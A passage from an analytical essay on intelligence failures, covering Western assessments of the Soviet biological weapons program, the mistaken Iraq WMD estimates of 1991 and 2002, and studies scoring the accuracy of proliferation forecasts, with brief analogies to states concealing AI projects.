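The right-hand column mostly follows Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides. The agency was right that the program existed and broke the treaty, but it missed much of the program's organization. Its booklet noted that the Soviet government had made biotechnology a top priority in 1974, but described the new industry as a real civilian effort whose methods the military was borrowing, when much of that industry was a cover for the weapons program. The agency wrote the booklet for the public, so its analysts may have known more than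 it contained.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas reviewed the declassified reports and graded them by period. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of their book, quotes their assessment that the reports were thin before 1972, "meager and often of dubious value during 1970-1979", and a little better in the 1980s. The quality was therefore lowest when Biopreparat was growing fastest. Davis blames Western governments. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the treaty was signed, they transferred or retired their specialists, cut budgets and closed the intelligence desks that had followed the subject. In 1979 a senior British official still described the threat as nebulous.

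### The Sverdlovsk deaths

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, a bacterial disease whose hardy spores can kill when inhaled. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. That October, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report in the West, which described a germ accident but gave no details. The CIA had heard similar rumors from an émigré, and wrote the same month that an accident at a weapons laboratory was one possible explanation but that the evidence was insufficient.

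Fuller press reports followed in early 1980. According to Wampler and Blanton, US analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted communications from the previous spring. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defense minister. The intelligence services had collected this evidence during the outbreak but recognized its significance only after newspapers reported where and when the outbreak had happened.

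In a March 1980 assessment, now available as the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a committee of US agencies found a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active weapons program at the Sverdlovsk site, because the accident seemed to involve far more of the germ than vaccine work would need. The State Department dissented. It agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

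The CIA asked Meselson to examine the evidence, and he doubted it. Textbooks gave inhaled anthrax an incubation time of five to seven days, but new cases had appeared for six weeks. That seemed to fit contaminated meat, which people can store and eat later, better than a cloud of spores, which would pass within a day. Government analysts suggested that people had first breathed in spores and later eaten meat from infected cattle. Meselson found no evidence of intestinal anthrax in the reports, which came mostly from Soviet doctors at second hand, and this made him trust the sources less.

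The Reagan administration was also accusing Soviet allies of using a fungal poison, "yellow rain," against troops in Southeast Asia. Later investigations, some involving Meselson, failed to substantiate the charge. Wampler and Blanton think the episode probably strengthened his doubts about Sverdlovsk. If so, an unsubstantiated charge made him less willing to believe a true one. Both charges appeared in the opening pages of the 1986 booklet.

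In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their account at meetings in the United States, and he called it "completely plausible". The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. Decades later, in the Statecraft interview, he remembered having had no strong belief either way, which is hard to reconcile with his testimony.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, Meselson led a team to the city, where Russian pathologists showed them autopsy slides with the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. His wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, asked the victims' families where each person had lived and worked. The team also found studies from the 1950s which indicated that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson's paper on the findings, places most of the victims in a narrow zone running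 downwind from the military site, with animal deaths farther along the same line. US analysts had been right that the spores came from the site, but they had probably not needed the second wave of infection, from contaminated meat, to explain the timing of the cases.

The dispute then moved to how much had escaped. Meselson estimated between a few milligrams and a gram. The Defense Intelligence Agency had written of as much as 22 pounds (10 kilograms), at least ten thousand times more. The amount bears on whether work at the site broke the treaty. The agency itself estimated that ordinary laboratory work could release milligrams to grams, while a production accident could release from 50 grams to 300 kilograms. A release of under a gram therefore fits defensive research, which the treaty permits. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, recalled that he and other experts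 "hooted" at Meselson's figure. The best evidence that Compound 19 was a factory comes from people who knew the program, including Alibek.

### Why satellites and intercepts could not settle it

The CIA knew where Compound 19 was, but proving what went on inside the buildings was difficult. A senior CIA official gave Meselson the exact coordinates for a visit that the Soviets then cancelled. Meselson also says that a Soviet diplomat later asked him for the coordinates, because the Soviet foreign ministry had to declare the site under the treaty and the defense ministry would not tell it where the laboratory was.

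Most of the equipment was dual-use. The Soviet Union grew more than a million tons of microbial protein a year as livestock feed and also used fermentation to make vaccines and antibiotics, so a large new fermentation plant had an innocent explanation, as a large new data center usually would. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that a plant could produce anthrax from start to finish in 96 hours, so a government would not need to keep much on hand. A factory could make legal products in peacetime and hold its weapons capacity in reserve.

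Unlike nuclear material or a missile test, a sealed building full of bacteria also gave off no signal that a distant sensor could detect. A photograph of a plant is evidence of a weapons program only if the features it shows are more common at weapons plants than at civilian ones. If nine in ten weapons plants and nine in ten vaccine plants have the same fences, tanks and filtered vents, seeing those features leaves an analyst as uncertain as before.

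Open-air testing was easier to see. The 1986 booklet included the test site on Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea. Meselson recalls photographs of marked-out grids there, but he remembers the island as a chemical weapons range. The tests could also pass as defensive. In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, admitted that Soviet staff had built copies of American germ bombs and set them off on an Aral Sea island, but claimed they had done so to learn how to assess an attack.

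The treaty gave governments no way to resolve such doubts. Leitenberg notes that Britain's original draft included verification and a ban on weapons research, and that American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The treaty allowed defensive research and set no limit on its scale. An intercept showing that an institute was growing plague would not have proved a violation, because vaccine laboratories grow it too.

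The West therefore depended on human sources, and it had few. Informants on Sverdlovsk were mostly doctors and émigrés repeating what others had told them. Recruiting someone inside Biopreparat would often not have been enough, since most employees officially knew only the cover story. An agent had to be one of the few with the right clearance, and none of them seems to have come forward until 1989.

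### Pasechnik, Alibek and the confrontation with Moscow

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989, according to Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). During a visit to France, he walked into the British embassy in Paris. Officers checked his identity and flew him to England within hours. Zilinskas's 2016 paper dates the defection to March 1989, but Leitenberg also gives October, and Soviet officials' preparations in the following months fit the later date. The public learned of Pasechnik only in 1994.

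Pasechnik explained the purpose of the civilian network, which photographs could not show. He described its scale and its work on genetically altered germs, and British officials quietly shared this with Washington. He knew much less about the military institutes. Alibek, who defected in the fall of 1992, had been the network's deputy director and had earlier run one of its largest production plants, so he could describe manufacturing as well as research.

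Britain and the United States did not act on Pasechnik's account at once. President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, at Malta five weeks after the defection and did not mention it. On May 14, 1990, the two countries' ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest in private. Hoffman's account of the Soviet response draws on papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member. They show that Soviet officials were arguing over the cover-up months before the protest. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defense minister objected that this would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry withdrew the idea.

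The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a memo on the program. Hoffman calls the memo very selective and reads it as evidence that Soviet officials deceived their own president as well as foreigners. Biopreparat and the commission that ran military industry prepared a reply to the ambassadors. Alibek took it to a deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, who said he knew none of it was true. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons."

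When British and American experts first entered Biopreparat sites in January 1991, the program's managers had already begun to dismantle it. Leitenberg reports that by November 1986 the Politburo had discussed destroying the stockpiles and bomb-filling machines, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. The military obtained repeated delays, but between 1989 and 1991 it removed the machines and destroyed the stocks. Advanced research continued, and the visitors left more suspicious than they had come. The prospect of inspections did more to shrink the stockpile than years of American accusations, but it also gave the military time to remove the plainest evidence before anyone arrived.

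### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement

Boris Yeltsin, the first Russian president, had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were true and that the deaths there had come from an accident at a weapons site. He said so publicly in May. He recalled that after the outbreak the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, had asked the defense minister to scrap the production facilities, but that the military had moved them to another region instead. The replacement plant was at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, and the United States learned its full extent only after Kazakhstan became independent and let an American team visit in 1995.

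In April 1992 Yeltsin banned the program by decree, but progress then stalled. Leitenberg called Russia's declaration to the other treaty members that year a "débâcle," and another scientist defected from Pasechnik's old institute. American and British officials pressed for talks in Moscow, and in September the three governments signed the Trilateral Statement. Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and that experimental production lines had run until March 1992. It also promised access to the military institutes.

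Visits to Biopreparat sites between 1992 and 1994 confirmed what the American and British governments believed, but their experts never got into the military institutes. Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides describe how Russian officials blocked them. The agreement also allowed Russian teams to visit American and British sites. Russian negotiators insisted that all sides first settle definitions and rules for every visit, arguing that the lack of such rules had led to false accusations. They also asked to inspect American military medical laboratories overseas. By 1996 the process had ended, and Yeltsin had told President Bill Clinton to stop raising the matter. A separate effort to add a verification protocol to the convention ended when the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

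Leitenberg finds that Yeltsin either never meant to open the military sites or could not make his own officials do it. Western governments contributed to the failure by keeping the original protest quiet and by not wanting to weaken first Gorbachev and then Yeltsin at home. By the end, the two governments had excellent evidence of cheating but could not use it to gain access to the sites.

### The Soviet false alarm

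Soviet officials made the opposite error about the United States. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in front of the press. Many Soviet officials kept claiming that a secret program continued, and at least some of them believed it. Davis writes that the Soviets did not think the Americans would be so foolish as to give up the weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers, and complained that the visit was superficial.

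Everyone from the secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where KGB officers said, without offering evidence, that the United States was still doing offensive work. Some listeners found this crude, but Zilinskas thinks military scientists and planners may have believed it. Senior intelligence chiefs probably had enough raw information to know it was false. The suspicion was also hard to refute, because the Americans had supposedly moved the work to universities and companies, and touring an empty army laboratory could not disprove that.

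US agencies had helped to create the belief. Leitenberg's slides describe a deception effort that the FBI and the Army ran from the mid-1960s. The agencies used double agents, including Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, to mislead Moscow about which germs the United States was studying. After Nixon's announcement, they added the false claim that the United States had kept a covert offensive program. In mid-1971, while the US government was working to conclude a treaty banning biological weapons, FBI officials briefed a group at the State Department. Someone at the briefing alerted the White House, and the effort ended. Nobody has established whether the Soviets ever received a correction.

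It is uncertain how much the deception mattered, and the two historians' claims about it vary in strength. The Federation of American Scientists quotes them calling it "a horrendous mistake" and reports their view that it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger claim, that the deception may have led to the "massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. The timing makes this possible, since the false reports were circulating when Soviet leaders approved the new program. But Leitenberg also records that none of the available Politburo documents mention the American reports, and that no former Soviet scientist he interviewed had heard of them.

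The expansion had other causes. Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology, and the General Staff believed in the early 1970s that the United States was ahead in most strategic weapons. Zilinskas adds the military buildup against China after the border clashes of 1969. The deception probably made an existing argument for the program easier to win. The false belief lasted after the deception ended. When Bush confronted Gorbachev in 1990, Gorbachev replied that he had heard the Americans had biological weapons, and Zaikov made the same charge in his memo. A state that hinted at a secret AI project to intimidate a rival would run a similar risk, since the rival could use the hint to justify its own project long after the bluff had ended.

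### Limits of the testimony

Almost everything outsiders know about the program comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. They did not attend the meetings where Soviet leaders made the main decisions, and they knew little about most of the program because it was compartmentalized to hide it from foreigners. Zilinskas points out that nobody from the Ministry of Defense has spoken truthfully about its part in the program. Scholars therefore still can't say whom the Soviet Union meant to attack with these weapons, or in what circumstances.

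Memory and self-interest affect the details of defectors' accounts. Alibek claimed that the Soviet Union had prepared SS-18 intercontinental missiles to carry germs, and Davis wrote in 1999 that missiles with plague warheads were ready before 1985. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that nobody completed or tested such an SS-18 system. Alibek had not mentioned it in his debriefings, and US intelligence agencies do not believe it existed. A defector who publishes a book has reasons to exaggerate, though Alibek may have repeated in good faith something that colleagues told him.

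Two other kinds of evidence support the defectors' main claim. The Katayev papers, which Soviet officials wrote for one another, confirm that the program existed and that its managers hid it. Western teams also visited the Biopreparat plants. Neither source covers the three military institutes, which remain closed. The Russian government again denies that the Soviet Union had an offensive program, and Russian law forbids former employees to discuss it.

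The American record is incomplete as well. The CIA and perhaps other agencies still hold an unknown number of classified reports on the program, and little from after 1990 has been released. Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists than from declassified files. Their low grade for US intelligence applies only to the reports they could read.

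## Official inquiries: Iraq's missed program of 1991 and imagined program of 2002

Western intelligence services made opposite errors about Iraq within twelve years. Before the Gulf War of early 1991, they badly underestimated Saddam Hussein's nuclear and biological weapons programs. In October 2002 the US agencies reported that Iraq was pursuing such programs again, when in fact they no longer existed. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The invasion gave American investigators access to Iraqi documents, scientists and eventually Saddam himself, so they could compare the estimates with the facts far more fully than historians have been able to for Soviet biological weapons.

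### Who investigated, and what they left out

Five official bodies published major reports between 2004 and 2016. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence came first, in July 2004. According to a later summary by the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation under Sir John Chilcot, the committee found that most of the main judgments in the October 2002 estimate overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it. The committee said that "group think," a shared presumption that Iraq had active programs, led analysts to play down contrary evidence. It postponed the question of how the Bush administration had used the intelligence and did not finish answering it until 2008.

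Lord Butler's committee reported on British intelligence the same month. It was instructed to concentrate on structures and procedures rather than individuals. It found no deliberate distortion, but it found that warnings about how thin the intelligence was had been left out of the dossier the British government published in September 2002. The Iraq Survey Group, made up of 1,300 to 1,400 Americans, Britons and Australians, searched Iraq. Charles Duelfer, who led its final phase, published the results in autumn 2004. The group set out to establish what Iraq had possessed, and left others to judge the intelligence agencies.

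President George W. Bush also appointed a commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), is a detailed account of how the American agencies went wrong. The commissioners had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. They claimed at the start to have unfettered access to the agencies' reports on Iraqi weapons, including articles from the president's daily intelligence brief, but later wrote that they had seen only a limited cross-section of the briefs.

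The Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, had the widest scope, covering British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009 as well as the intelligence. It concluded that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty the intelligence did not justify. It was not a court and took no position on whether the war was legal.

### The underestimates of 1991

In November 1990, US intelligence agencies had detected no formal, coordinated nuclear weapons program in Iraq, and they concluded that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they learned from defectors and other sources that Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. One method separated the isotopes with magnets. Another used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier isotope outward. By 1990 Iraqi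 engineers had built four centrifuges, some with foreign help. The Robb-Silberman commission quotes the agencies' admission that Iraq "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected."

Saddam's government made the error harder to correct. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and head of military industry, ordered officials to collect and hide incriminating documents and equipment. In early summer 1991 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted to large programs but concealed part of the centrifuge work. A separate UN body, UNSCOM, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In early 1995 its inspectors showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its civilian laboratories could use, and in August Kamil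 defected. Iraq then admitted it had made 30,165 liters of biological agents before the war and had armed 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with them. US agencies had estimated it might have made up to 1,000 liters.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year. It had disposed of its biological stocks in 1991 and 1992, because the inspections were more intrusive than Saddam expected. It kept a germ plant at Al-Hakam, which inspectors had destroyed by the end of 1996. So when the disclosures of 1995 convinced foreign analysts that Iraq lied about its weapons, it had few left. Kamil told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed the old stocks and that the programs were moribund. Jervis points out that the public heard the opposite, and he cannot explain why analysts gave the original testimony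 so little weight.

### The October 2002 estimate

For the rest of the 1990s the agencies were suspicious but careful. In 1997 they judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a nuclear weapon, and admitted they did not know whether it had started. Inspectors left in 1998, after Saddam stopped cooperating with them. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps toward a renewed nuclear program. They later changed their minds because of reports of biological weapons plants on trucks, which began to arrive in 2000, and Iraq's attempt to buy aluminum tubes, which they learned of in March 2001.

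Members of Congress asked for an estimate in September 2002, and the agencies wrote one in about three weeks instead of the usual several months.

| What the agencies judged | Confidence and dissent | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade, though hardly before 2007 | Moderate confidence. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw a limited effort at most | The program ended in 1991, and Iraq's ability to revive it then declined |
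| Iraq had biological weapons, a larger program than before 1991, and mobile factories | High confidence | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992 and had no mobile factories |
| Iraq had renewed chemical weapons production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of agent | High confidence, with "little specific information" on the stockpile | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991, with no credible sign of new production |
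| Iraq was developing drones, probably to spread germs | Air Force intelligence dissented | Analysts had set aside evidence that the drones were for reconnaissance |

The agencies were right that Iraq had longer-range missiles than the UN allowed. The dissenters came closer to the truth than the majority, but none of them claimed that Iraq had stopped. The State Department's bureau made the weaker claim that the evidence did not establish a renewed nuclear program.

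Much of the doubt never reached the public. According to *WMD in Iraq*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study written during the weapons hunt, the excerpts declassified in July 2003 contained forty caveats that public statements usually omitted. The version published before the war mentioned that some "specialists" disagreed about the tubes, when whole agencies did. It also omitted the judgment that Saddam was unlikely to give such weapons to terrorists unless he became desperate. Even in the classified text, the weaknesses were hard to spot. It stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program before acknowledging, on page 13, that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear work than they had before the Gulf War.

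### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum abroad and gave information to German intelligence. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost a hundred of his reports. They described truck-mounted factories that made biological agents and moved to evade inspectors. He claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed twelve workers. Largely because of him, the agencies went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging, with high confidence, that it had them.

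The Germans would not let Americans question Curveball, saying that he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. One American official met him in May 2000 to look for medical signs of the accident. The results were inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a bad hangover. In 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service warned the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his story was true. Satellite images also showed a wall across the path he said the trucks took. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites.

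Nobody took full responsibility for checking Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency's officers considered themselves a "conduit" and left the matter to analysts. The analysts asked whether his story was detailed, technically feasible and consistent with what they already believed, tests that a well-read liar could pass. In the estimate they attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources, but apart from Curveball there were only three, with one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, which went into the estimate.

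Some CIA officers had doubts too. In autumn 2002 the head of the division that dealt with the German service had lunch with its representative, who told him that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up. At a meeting on December 19 an officer from that division argued that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. The analyst who knew the reports best defended him, and the official who had called the meeting sided with her. The division head says he later warned the CIA's deputy director, and then warned its director, George Tenet, the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council in February 2003. The deputy director did not remember a warning, and Tenet denied receiving one. The Robb-Silberman commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell about these doubts, and he used Curveball's claims in his speech.

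After the invasion, Curveball's former supervisors told investigators that he had lost his job in 1995, and travel records showed that he was outside Iraq when the accident supposedly happened. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency concluded that he had invented the story, perhaps to gain permanent asylum. His reports also affected the chemical estimate. A senior analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been moving toward the view that Iraq had little chemical weapons work, but reversed direction because of Curveball's claims about germs. An engineer who claimed to have worked on a rival's covert AI project might mislead a government just as easily, because analysts would have little except their own expectations to test his story against.

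### The aluminum tubes

The tubes were 81 millimeters across and made of a strong aluminum alloy, 7075-T6. Iraq could have used them as centrifuge rotors or as casings for its 81-millimeter artillery rocket, the Nasser 81. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed they were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought rockets were more likely, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

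Analysts could have settled much of this by looking up facts. Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that the Nasser 81 used this alloy, and the tubes it now wanted matched the earlier ones exactly, including in wall thickness. The Army's center for conventional weapons nevertheless judged the tubes very unlikely to be rocket casings. Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the rocket's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. The Army's opinion made CIA analysts more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. When a CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

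The tubes could work in a centrifuge, but poorly. Iraq's best design from before the Gulf War could separate four to five times as much uranium. With the tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough for 100,000 to 150,000, and no country seeking a bomb had ever operated so many. The estimate's drafters also treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of the project's importance, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a tube made to looser standards.

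The strict manufacturing standards for the tubes had looked suspicious to the CIA. The Iraq Survey Group learned that Iraqi engineers had tightened the standards in the hope of making the rockets more accurate, and partly to look effective to a demanding boss. It found no evidence of a centrifuge project. Some facts still did not fit the rocket explanation well, since Iraq was accepting cruder local tubes for the same rockets while it tried to import better ones.

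Each agency had one vote, so the phrase "most agencies believe" put the Department of Energy in a minority on a question about centrifuges and hid its expertise in them. The department then weakened its own dissent by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, partly because of a report that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. The report came from documents that the IAEA recognized as forgeries as soon as it received them. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000," which was a Friday.

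### Missing records read as hidden weapons

Part of the UN inspectors' job was to compare what Iraq said it had made and destroyed with what it had imported and could have produced. They listed the differences as unaccounted for. Iraq had declared 8,500 liters of anthrax, for example, but UNSCOM calculated that it could have made about 24,000. Hans Blix, who led the inspections when they resumed in late 2002, warned the Security Council about such unaccounted-for items: "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." He added that he could not exclude it either. Bush told Americans that the inspectors had concluded Iraq likely made two to four times the biological agents it had admitted to, but they had said only that Iraq might have imported enough growth medium to do so.

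The agencies' figure of up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons rested mostly on gaps of this kind and on Iraq's production capacity. Satellite pictures from spring 2002 showed vehicles moving goods at ammunition depots. Analysts took the goods to be chemical weapons and concluded from this that Iraq had made much of the stockpile in the past year. But the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, and the analysts did not know by how much. At least some of the extra activity they saw may have come from the extra pictures. The Robb-Silberman commission calls this kind of reasoning "layering," in which analysts build one judgment on another and lose track of the uncertainty in the first.

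Iraq's records were incomplete for reasons unrelated to hidden weapons. Iraq had destroyed the stocks secretly, without inspectors present. According to postwar studies that Jervis cites, Iraqi scientists would not account for much of the missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. Officials held back papers on the use of chemical weapons in the war with Iran because they expected lawsuits.

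American policy required Iraq to prove it had no banned weapons. The demand was defensible because Iraq had been caught lying, but analysts also used it as a standard for judging evidence. A country that has destroyed its weapons in secret may be unable to meet that standard. A state that had closed a covert AI project and erased the files would probably face the same problem if a rival later learned of the project.

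### Did the miss cause the false alarm?

The inquiries offer a good deal of support for the claim that the error of 1991 caused the error of 2002. The agencies knew they had been wrong in 1991, and the Robb-Silberman commission writes that this "humbling discovery" influenced their assessments throughout the early 1990s and afterwards. The National Intelligence Council later observed that analysts in 2002 feared they might "be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991."

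Analysts then required less evidence to conclude that Iraq had weapons and more to conclude that it did not. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a well-placed, reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. Such a source would have been almost impossible to find, because probably only six or seven senior officials knew of Saddam's decision to stop.

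Finally, the commissioners write that analysts, "chastened by the effectiveness of Iraq's deceptions before the Gulf War," treated contrary information as a sign of further concealment. A CIA memorandum about the mobile factories argued that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden." Before the war, several human sources had told the agencies that Iraq had no such weapons. One said Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Intelligence officers dismissed such accounts as disinformation. Butler's committee also noticed a tendency in British assessments to overreact to earlier mistakes.

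A hypothetical example shows how this last habit affects a judgment. Suppose analysts think it 80 percent likely that Iraq has a hidden program, and that each major search has a 40 percent chance of finding one that exists. The probability should fall to about 71 percent after one search that finds nothing, and to about 24 percent after five independent ones. If the analysts assume that Iraq can defeat any search, the probability stays at 80 percent however many searches fail. Even on that assumption, they would be wrong to treat failed searches as evidence of a well-hidden program, because a search is never more likely to find nothing when a program exists than when none does.

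The record is weakest on whether the 1991 failure caused the 2002 one. Much of the evidence is what analysts said afterwards, and they had reason to blame their errors on having once been fooled by Saddam, which is more forgivable than carelessness. The timing also limits the claim, because analysts remembered 1991 throughout the following decade, yet until 2000 they kept reporting that they had no firm evidence of renewed nuclear work. They became alarmed only when Curveball's reports and the tubes arrived. Experts at the State and Energy Departments knew the same history and still rejected the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges. The memory of 1991 therefore does not explain when the agencies became alarmed, but it helps explain why they accepted poor evidence of a weapons program and were not reassured by good evidence against one.

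Analysts also remembered embarrassments other than Iraq in 1991. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld had criticized the agencies for assuming that rival states could not adapt imported goods to build missiles. Jervis thinks analysts applied that lesson when they examined the tubes. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cites a similar explanation from Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general. He attributed Israel's own inflated estimates of Iraqi weapons to a habit of punishing analysts, which began after Israeli intelligence failed before the 1973 war.

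### Rival explanations

The Robb-Silberman commission found no evidence that the Bush administration pressured the agencies into the estimate, and the analysts it interviewed uniformly denied that pressure had changed their judgments. These denials prove little, since analysts who felt pressured may have been unwilling to say so. Richard Kerr, who led an internal CIA review, replied "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you" when a Senate interviewer told him that the committee could not find anyone who had felt pushed.

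Jervis draws better evidence from comparisons. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active weapons programs. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the services shared intelligence with one another and may have been repeating the same sources. US analysts formed many of their beliefs under President Bill Clinton, and the CIA adopted its view of the tubes in spring 2001, before there was significant pressure. The agencies also resisted the Bush administration on the point where its wishes were clearest, denying that Iraq had a working relationship with al-Qaeda.

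Politics probably had more effect on the agencies' certainty and willingness to reconsider. An Energy Department analyst admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. After UN inspectors returned in November 2002, they saw the tubes being used as rocket parts and found nothing at a supposed germ weapons site, but the agencies did not reassess. By then a CIA manager had told a doubtful officer that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

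Much of the agencies' ignorance about Iraq's weapons programs came from the departure of the inspectors in 1998. The inspectors had supplied a large share of what the agencies knew, and after they left, the CIA had no Iraqi sources of its own reporting on the programs. One senior policymaker said that the agencies were "running on fumes." But a lack of information does not make an estimate too high or too low, and analysts did not change their minds when the inspectors went back. In place of the missing information, analysts relied on what they had learned from Iraq's earlier lies.

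Saddam also did a great deal to mislead the intelligence services. He wanted an end to UN sanctions, which required him to show that he had disarmed, but he also wanted Iran and his opponents at home to think he might still have the weapons. He obstructed inspectors until they could no longer work. Even a service with no memory of 1991 could reasonably have suspected him. But his behavior does not excuse the treatment of the tubes, because their dimensions were on file regardless of what he was hiding.

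Jervis argues that the inference was reasonable. Saddam had used chemical weapons and hidden his programs before, he had money and technicians, and he seemed to have no other reason to obstruct the inspectors. In Jervis's view, the evidence was good enough for a civil suit but not for a criminal conviction. He faults the agencies mainly for being too certain, and for not seeing how much they relied on plausibility rather than specific reports. He thinks better analysis would have lowered their confidence without changing their conclusion.

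The commissioners agree with much of this. They call the starting hypothesis reasonable but say it "hardened into a presumption." Unlike Jervis, they think the agencies could have come much closer to the truth. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. Jervis replies that such a paper would have persuaded nobody, because the true story was less believable than the false one. The dispute cannot be settled conclusively, but the evidence on the tubes supports the commissioners. Careful analysts could have found the answer in existing files, and without the tubes the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. On the wider question of whether Saddam had disarmed, Jervis's case is stronger, because even many opponents of the war assumed he had not.

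Jervis himself accepts a version of the overcorrection argument. Iraq's record made a hidden program plausible, and analysts were right to consider it. Their mistake was to also use it to discount new evidence, so that Iraq's actions after 1991 could hardly affect their judgment.

### What Iraqi leaders believed

Saddam also misjudged the Americans. By late 2002 he had persuaded himself that the United States would not attack, because it had already achieved its aim of a military presence in the region. He feared that unlimited inspections would reveal his location to assassins. Iraqi officials resisted letting scientists meet inspectors in private, because the regime regarded any private meeting with foreigners as a security threat. American analysts thought he was protecting weapons, but his concern was largely his own safety.

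He also reportedly believed that the CIA already knew the weapons were gone. If so, he overestimated its ability to detect programs or rule them out, and he would have seen American accusations as a pretext that would remain however open he was. A rival that thinks a government's intelligence is nearly perfect has little reason to correct that government's mistakes.

Saddam's secrecy had misled even his own senior commanders. When he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, they were surprised, and many apparently went on believing that he had kept some chemical weapons in reserve.

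## Tallies of many estimates: how often intelligence misses and how often it exaggerates

Investigators studied the Iraq estimates, and historians return to the missile gap, because those estimates were wrong. To learn how often intelligence services fail, someone has to collect every estimate of a certain type, decide what counts as correct, and compare each one with what became known later. Most services do not track the accuracy of their own forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). Scholars have made such comparisons for several groups of estimates, mostly about nuclear weapons.

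### American predictions of who would seek the bomb

Between 1957 and 1966, US intelligence agencies repeatedly judged which countries wanted nuclear weapons or soon would. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored 199 of these judgments, covering about 35 countries, and found that nearly 80 percent were correct. He counted a judgment as correct if the agencies gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the forecast period, normally ten years, or if they gave it less than even odds and it did not happen. He left out another 54 judgments because words like "could" and "might" made them impossible to check.

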